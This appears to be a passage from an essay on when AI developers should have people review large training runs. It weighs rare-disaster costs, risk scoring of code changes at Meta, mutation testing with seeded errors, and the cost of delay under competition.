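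Rare disasters can outweigh everything in the table. Suppose the large run might also contain an error that would cause $10 billion of damage. If the chance of such an error is 1 in 10,000 and *d* is still 0.2, the review is worth another $200,000 on average. If the chance is one in a million, it is worth only another $2,000. Nobody can measure probabilities this small from experience, so a more practical question is how large the chance would have to be to change the decision. For the review with ten false alarms, which loses $10,500, the answer is about 1 in 190,000. A developer that can't confidently rule out a chance that large has a reason to keep the review.

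That conclusion still depends on whether the review can catch the dangerous error. A value of *d* measured on wrong learning rates may be much too high for an unfamiliar failure. If the true value were 2 percentage points instead of 20, the break-even chance would be ten times higher, about 1 in 19,000. The developer should therefore separate test results by type of error and seed enough examples of each dangerous type.

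The hacking tests with an open internet connection affected outside organisations, so a developer that counts only its own wasted computing will underestimate *L* and review too little.

### Choosing which runs to review

Large software companies have had to decide which changes deserve a person's attention, because their engineers submit far more than anyone can examine closely. Meta used to freeze much of its code during busy periods such as Black Friday, and later began to hold back only the riskiest changes. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested how well a statistical model could have identified the changes behind past severe faults. It used facts such as the number of files changed and the author's experience with them:

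| Share of changes held back | Share of severe faults they caused |
|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% |

The riskiest 5% of changes caused severe faults at nearly four times the average rate. In the decision rule, *p* is therefore nearly four times larger for those changes, so reviewing them is worth the delay even if the possible loss is only about a quarter of what would justify reviewing an average change. But most of the severe faults came from changes outside the riskiest 10%. A language model trained on past changes did better, and the 10% of changes it rated riskiest accounted for about 42% of the faults.

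By 2026, Meta was using a risk score to let some code changes go live without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had reviewed over 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 of them into use. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. The system was designed to handle the safest changes, so the lower rate does not mean it is fifty times better than a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish cause and effect.

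Other companies have moved away from blanket freezes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a system for Amazon's Prime Video that would flag risky changes for human review and leave the final decision to engineers.

An AI developer has far fewer large training runs than Meta has code changes, so it probably can't train a model to score the risk of a run reliably. It can still use two simpler parts of Meta's system. Meta requires human review for some code regardless of its risk score, and an AI developer could do the same for runs with internet access, changes to the reward calculation and anything irreversible. Meta also approves some repetitive changes as a class once someone has vetted the program that makes them, and a developer could do this for routine evaluations.

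A risk score or a list of triggers can miss a kind of error that nobody expected, so the developer could also review a small random sample of the runs that don't meet any trigger. If the sample contains serious errors, the list needs more triggers. If repeated samples contain none, the developer has better evidence for not reviewing such runs.

### Reasons to doubt the measurements

Musa's objection to seeded errors has some support from software testing, where engineers make small artificial changes to code and check whether automatic tests detect them. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that when Google introduced the method, its developers at first judged 85% of the reported changes unproductive. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, cites research in which artificial faults resembled real ones overall but did not represent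 certain types of real fault.

The best evidence for seeding comes from *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), which analysed almost 15 million artificial faults at Google. It also examined serious bugs that engineers had already fixed, and found that mutation testing would often have pointed to a gap in the tests that, once filled, could have caught the bug. But this is evidence about automatic tests, and people may find artificial faults easier or harder to notice than a program does.

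Copying faults from past incidents would make a test of AI procedures more realistic. A seeded error could give the grader access to the chain of thought, or remove the sentence that says which systems a model may attack. Omissions are especially important because they are harder to find than contradictions. In *Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks*, researchers had too few recorded errors to test their software, so they took examples from a professional body's list of high-risk failures and asked experts at each clinic for advice. They put errors into only 5% of the plans, which is closer to ordinary work than a test where every document has several errors.

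Reviewers may also try harder when they know they are being tested, as seems to have happened in the study of faulty plans at doctors' meetings. Court and colleagues did not tell their physicists which errors they were studying and asked them not to discuss what they found. Even so, one physicist who had never questioned a margin began to do so after the subject came up. A developer could ask its engineers to agree in advance to occasional tests over a year, then add the seeded copies to their normal work without identifying them. It should use the results to improve the review process rather than to rank individuals, which would give engineers a reason to flag everything.

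Developers do too few large runs to test review by counting accidents. If 1 run in 100 ended in a serious accident and review reduced that to 1 in 200, detecting the difference would take about 4,700 runs in each group, which is more than any developer could do. A developer can avoid this problem by planting errors in old documents and measuring how many the reviewers find, and several developers could combine their results. They would still have to assume that reviewers who find planted faults in an old document would also find the real ones in a new and unusually complicated run.

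Competition makes delay more expensive. In the middle column of the table, the review isn't worth the delay if each day costs more than $194,000, and a company racing to release a model before a competitor could easily estimate a higher cost. Some companies accept large delays anyway. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time.

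Delay harms a developer partly because its competitors keep working. If every leading developer spent the same day reviewing its largest runs, none would fall behind, and each would lose only a day's use of its machines and a day's income from the new model. Anthropic has argued that slowing down across the industry requires coordination with government and a way to verify that companies comply. Without such coordination and verification, a developer that reviews carefully may bear the losses from a delay while people outside the company get some of the benefit.
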